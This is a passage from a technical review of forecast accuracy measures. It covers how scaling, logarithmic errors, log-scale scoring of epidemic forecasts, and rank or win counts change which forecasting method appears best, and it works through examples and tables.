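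An extreme outlier has the opposite effect and leaves the series with almost no weight in the average. This has happened in the Weather benchmark, which comes from the German station. According to *CATF* (2026), its training data contain 50 carbon dioxide readings of −9999, a code for missing values, and these raise the standard deviation from 18.5 to 359 parts per million. A moderate-looking scaled error of 0.5 is therefore an error of about 180 parts per million, instead of about 9 without the codes. The codes also make the scaled squared error 377 times smaller, so carbon dioxide contributes very little to an average over the station's 21 variables. Excluding such codes before computing $\sigma$ would prevent this, but new results would no longer be comparable with the published ones.

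Even with sound data, standardising can change which model wins. *Deep-Learned Observation Operators for Artificial Intelligence Weather Forecasting Models* (2026) gives a toy example with two channels, whose scales are 5 and 1:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Channel 1, RMSE / scale | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Channel 2, RMSE / scale | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Average, scaled | 0.400 | 0.415 |
| Average, original units | 1.200 | 1.175 |

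Model B is slightly better on the larger-scale channel, which counts five times as much in original units. If the channels measure different quantities, such as temperature and pressure, the average in original units is meaningless and only the scaled average could be used.

Developers also choose between original and scaled units when they compute a model's training loss. Many forecasting networks divide each series by a scale $b$, such as its standard deviation, before processing it. Converting the forecasts back to original units before computing the loss multiplies each series' influence on the model by $b$ for absolute errors and by $b^2$ for squared errors. In *Scale-Invariant Training for Time Series Foundation Models*, Stepka, Potosnak and colleagues (2026) trained four network designs both ways, with the same data, starting values and learning rate in each pair. They ran each version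 with four random seeds and tested the models on six benchmarks. Computing the loss on the scaled values gave a lower MASE in all 24 comparisons, by 18.8% on average on GIFT-Eval, and a better weighted quantile loss in 21 of the 24. For smaller models trained on the competition data alone, MASE improved in 16 of 20 comparisons, but only by 1.9% on average.

The design isolates the effect of the loss well. But MASE weights series by their past changes, much as the scaled training loss does, so it was likely to favour that loss. The weighted quantile loss is scale-independent too. A company that pays for every unit missed would need to compare total errors in units, and training on the original scale might do better on that measure.

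### Logarithmic errors

A logarithmic error measures the ratio between the forecast $f$ and the outcome $y$. The log accuracy ratio is $\ln(f/y)$, so a forecast of double the outcome scores 0.69 and a forecast of half the outcome scores −0.69. For small errors it is close to the percentage error, so a forecast 5% too high scores 0.049.

Tofallis (2015) proposed the squared log ratio of forecast to actual in *A better measure of relative prediction accuracy for model selection*, as a replacement for MAPE, which systematically selects methods that forecast too low. Suppose sales will be either 50 or 200, with equal probability. A forecast of 100 is wrong by a factor of two either way. Its expected MAPE is 75%, while a forecast of 50 has an expected MAPE of 37.5%. The expected squared log ratio is lower for the forecast of 100, at 0.48 compared with 0.96 for the forecast of 50.

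Tofallis argues that relative accuracy matters most when the scatter in the data grows with their level. In his simulations of such data, the log ratio was far better than MAPE at choosing between models. He generated the scatter with a random multiplicative factor, the pattern the log ratio fits best, so the simulations don't show how it performs when errors have a fixed floor. He also proved that a model fitted by minimizing the squared log ratio predicts the geometric mean. Morley, Brito and Welling (2018), in *Measures of Model Performance Based On the Log Accuracy Ratio*, introduced measures of this kind to space weather.

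The geometric mean is lower than the ordinary mean, so some downward bias remains for anyone who needs totals. In the example, the geometric mean is 100 and average sales are 125. For the earlier series of values spread evenly between 10 and 50, which has a mean of 30, the best forecast is 27.5 under the squared log ratio and 22.4 under MAPE.

The log ratio is infinite when the outcome is zero, so evaluators usually add 1 to both values first. The root mean squared logarithmic error, which several retail forecasting contests have used, is

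$$\text{RMSLE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\left[\ln(f_{T+h}+1)-\ln(y_{T+h}+1)\right]^2}.$$

When $y$ is small, $\ln(y+1)$ is close to $y$, so the difference is close to the absolute error. When $y$ is large, the added 1 hardly matters and the difference is close to the log ratio. In the next table, every forecast is twice the outcome.

| Observed | Forecast | Absolute error | $\ln(f/y)$ | $\ln(f+1)-\ln(y+1)$ |
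|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.693 | 0.010 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.693 | 0.087 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.693 | 0.405 |
| 10 | 20 | 10 | 0.693 | 0.647 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

The score nearly equals the absolute error of 0.01 in the top row and equals the log ratio in the bottom row. The measure therefore stays small near zero and behaves like a percentage error far from it.

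With log(1 + y), the unit determines where the error changes from roughly absolute to roughly relative. Sales of 100 items against a forecast of 200 score 0.688. If an analyst records the same sales in thousands, the values are 0.1 and 0.2 and the score is 0.087. The added constant, like a floor in a ratio, therefore needs a justification from the application. The logarithm is also undefined for values of −1 or below, which rules out electricity prices and net sales because both can be negative.

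For intermittent demand, the forecast that minimises expected squared log error is no longer zero, but it is still very low. If a product sells 20 units in 30% of months and nothing in the others, the mean is 6 units, but the forecast with the lowest expected squared log error is $21^{0.3}-1$, about 1.5. With absolute log errors, the best forecast is zero, because taking logarithms doesn't change which value is the median.

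*Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) uses $\ln[(1+f)/(1+y)]$ to score predictions $f$ of the number of people $y$ who completed academic programmes, because 209 of its 608 actual counts were zero. A prediction of 1 for a count of 0 then has the same error as a prediction of 199 for a count of 99. That is reasonable for a study of whether predictions tend to be too high, but a university deciding how many seats to provide would care much more about the second error.

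### Scoring epidemics on a log scale

Logarithms suit epidemics because cases tend to grow or shrink by a percentage each week. Suppose a country has a steady 1,000 cases a week, and two forecasters get the weekly growth rate wrong by 0.2, one too low and one too high. After four weeks, they forecast 449 and 2,226 cases. Their errors are 551 and 1,226 cases, although both were equally wrong about growth. On the log scale, both errors are 0.8, which is four weeks times 0.2, so a constant error in the growth rate still produces a log-scale error that rises with the horizon.

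Bosse and colleagues compared scores calculated on the original counts with scores calculated on $\ln(x+1)$ for forecasts from seven models. The forecasts, submitted to the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub between March 2021 and December 2022, covered cases and deaths in 32 locations, one to four weeks ahead. They used the weighted interval score, which extends the absolute error to forecasts made up of several quantiles.

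On the original counts, scores rose almost in proportion to the size of the forecast. The fitted curve for cases two weeks ahead implies that a forecast of 100,000 has a typical score about 3,200 times that of a forecast of 10. On the log scale, the smaller forecast's typical score is about twice that of the larger one. Failing to predict a peak added a lot to the score on the original scale, while failing to predict a new wave when cases were still low added little. The log scale penalised the missed wave more and the missed peak less.

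Switching to the log scale hardly changed how models ranked on individual forecasts, but it did change their rankings by average score. The Hub's combined forecast came first on both scales. A model that had often overshot did better on the log scale. The Hub's simple baseline did worse because its ranges often included zero, and the logarithm stretches the distance between zero and small counts.

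Bosse and colleagues also varied the added constant. With 0.001 instead of 1, the smallest locations had the most influence on the average. With ten times the median count, the weights were much like those on the original scale. As a rule of thumb, the constant has little effect on values more than five times its size. They warn that log scores are unreliable when counts are zero or very small, and suggest trying a constant of 10 if low counts dominate.

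Their data were cleaner than most because they removed about 13% of the observations as anomalies. They also removed a few forecasts (less than 0.2% for each model) that were so wrong that they distorted the averages, though they say an ordinary evaluation should normally keep such forecasts.

They recommend using the log scale alongside the original one. This seems right, because a hospital that must find beds needs to know the error in patients, while a health agency watching for the next wave needs to know the error in growth.

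The square root suits Poisson counts better than the logarithm because it makes the size of the random error nearly constant. On the square-root scale, the unavoidable error has a standard deviation of about 0.5 at an average of 100 cases and about 0.3 at an average of 0.1. The square root also needs no added constant at zero. On the Hub's data it worked less well than the logarithm, since real epidemic counts vary much more than Poisson counts.

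### Ranks and wins

An evaluator can avoid choosing a scale by ranking the methods on each series and averaging the ranks, as the M and M3 competitions did. Another option is "percentage better", the share of series on which a method has a lower error than a benchmark. Neither requires dividing by the level or by past errors, so a series near zero counts the same as any other.

Neither measures the size of the errors. In the next table, two methods narrowly beat a benchmark on 19 of 20 series and lose to it on the last.

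| | MAE on each of 19 series | MAE on the last series | Average MAE | Percentage better | AvgRelMAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 10 | 10 | 10 | | 1 |
| Method A | 9 | 1,000 | 58.6 | 95% | 1.14 |
| Method B | 9 | 11 | 9.1 | 95% | 0.91 |

Methods A and B both have a percentage better of 95% and an average rank of 1.05 against the benchmark, although method A's last error is a hundred times the benchmark's. Neither measure depends on how much larger one error is than another, which also helps to explain why counts of wins did so well in Armstrong and Collopy's tests of consistency.

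Average ranks also depend on which other methods are included. Suppose method C beats method D on three series and loses on two, so their average ranks are 1.4 and 1.6. Now add method E, which comes last on the first three series and falls between D and C on the other two. C's average rank becomes 1.8 while D's stays at 1.6, so D is now ahead, although neither method's forecasts changed. Percentage better against a fixed benchmark doesn't depend on which other methods are included.

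When many series are close to zero, ties need to be reported separately from wins and losses. In the earlier example of 1,000 slow-moving products, the naive forecast was perfect for about 168 of them, so no method could beat it on more than 83%. A method that was also perfect on those products would tie with it there and be credited with no wins.

An evaluator can expose a failure like method A's by counting the errors above a chosen limit, a measure that Hewamalage and colleagues credit to Wong. With a limit of 100 units, method A exceeds it on one series in 20 and method B on none. The limit should depend on the user's situation. It could be, for example, the number of units that would exhaust the safety stock.
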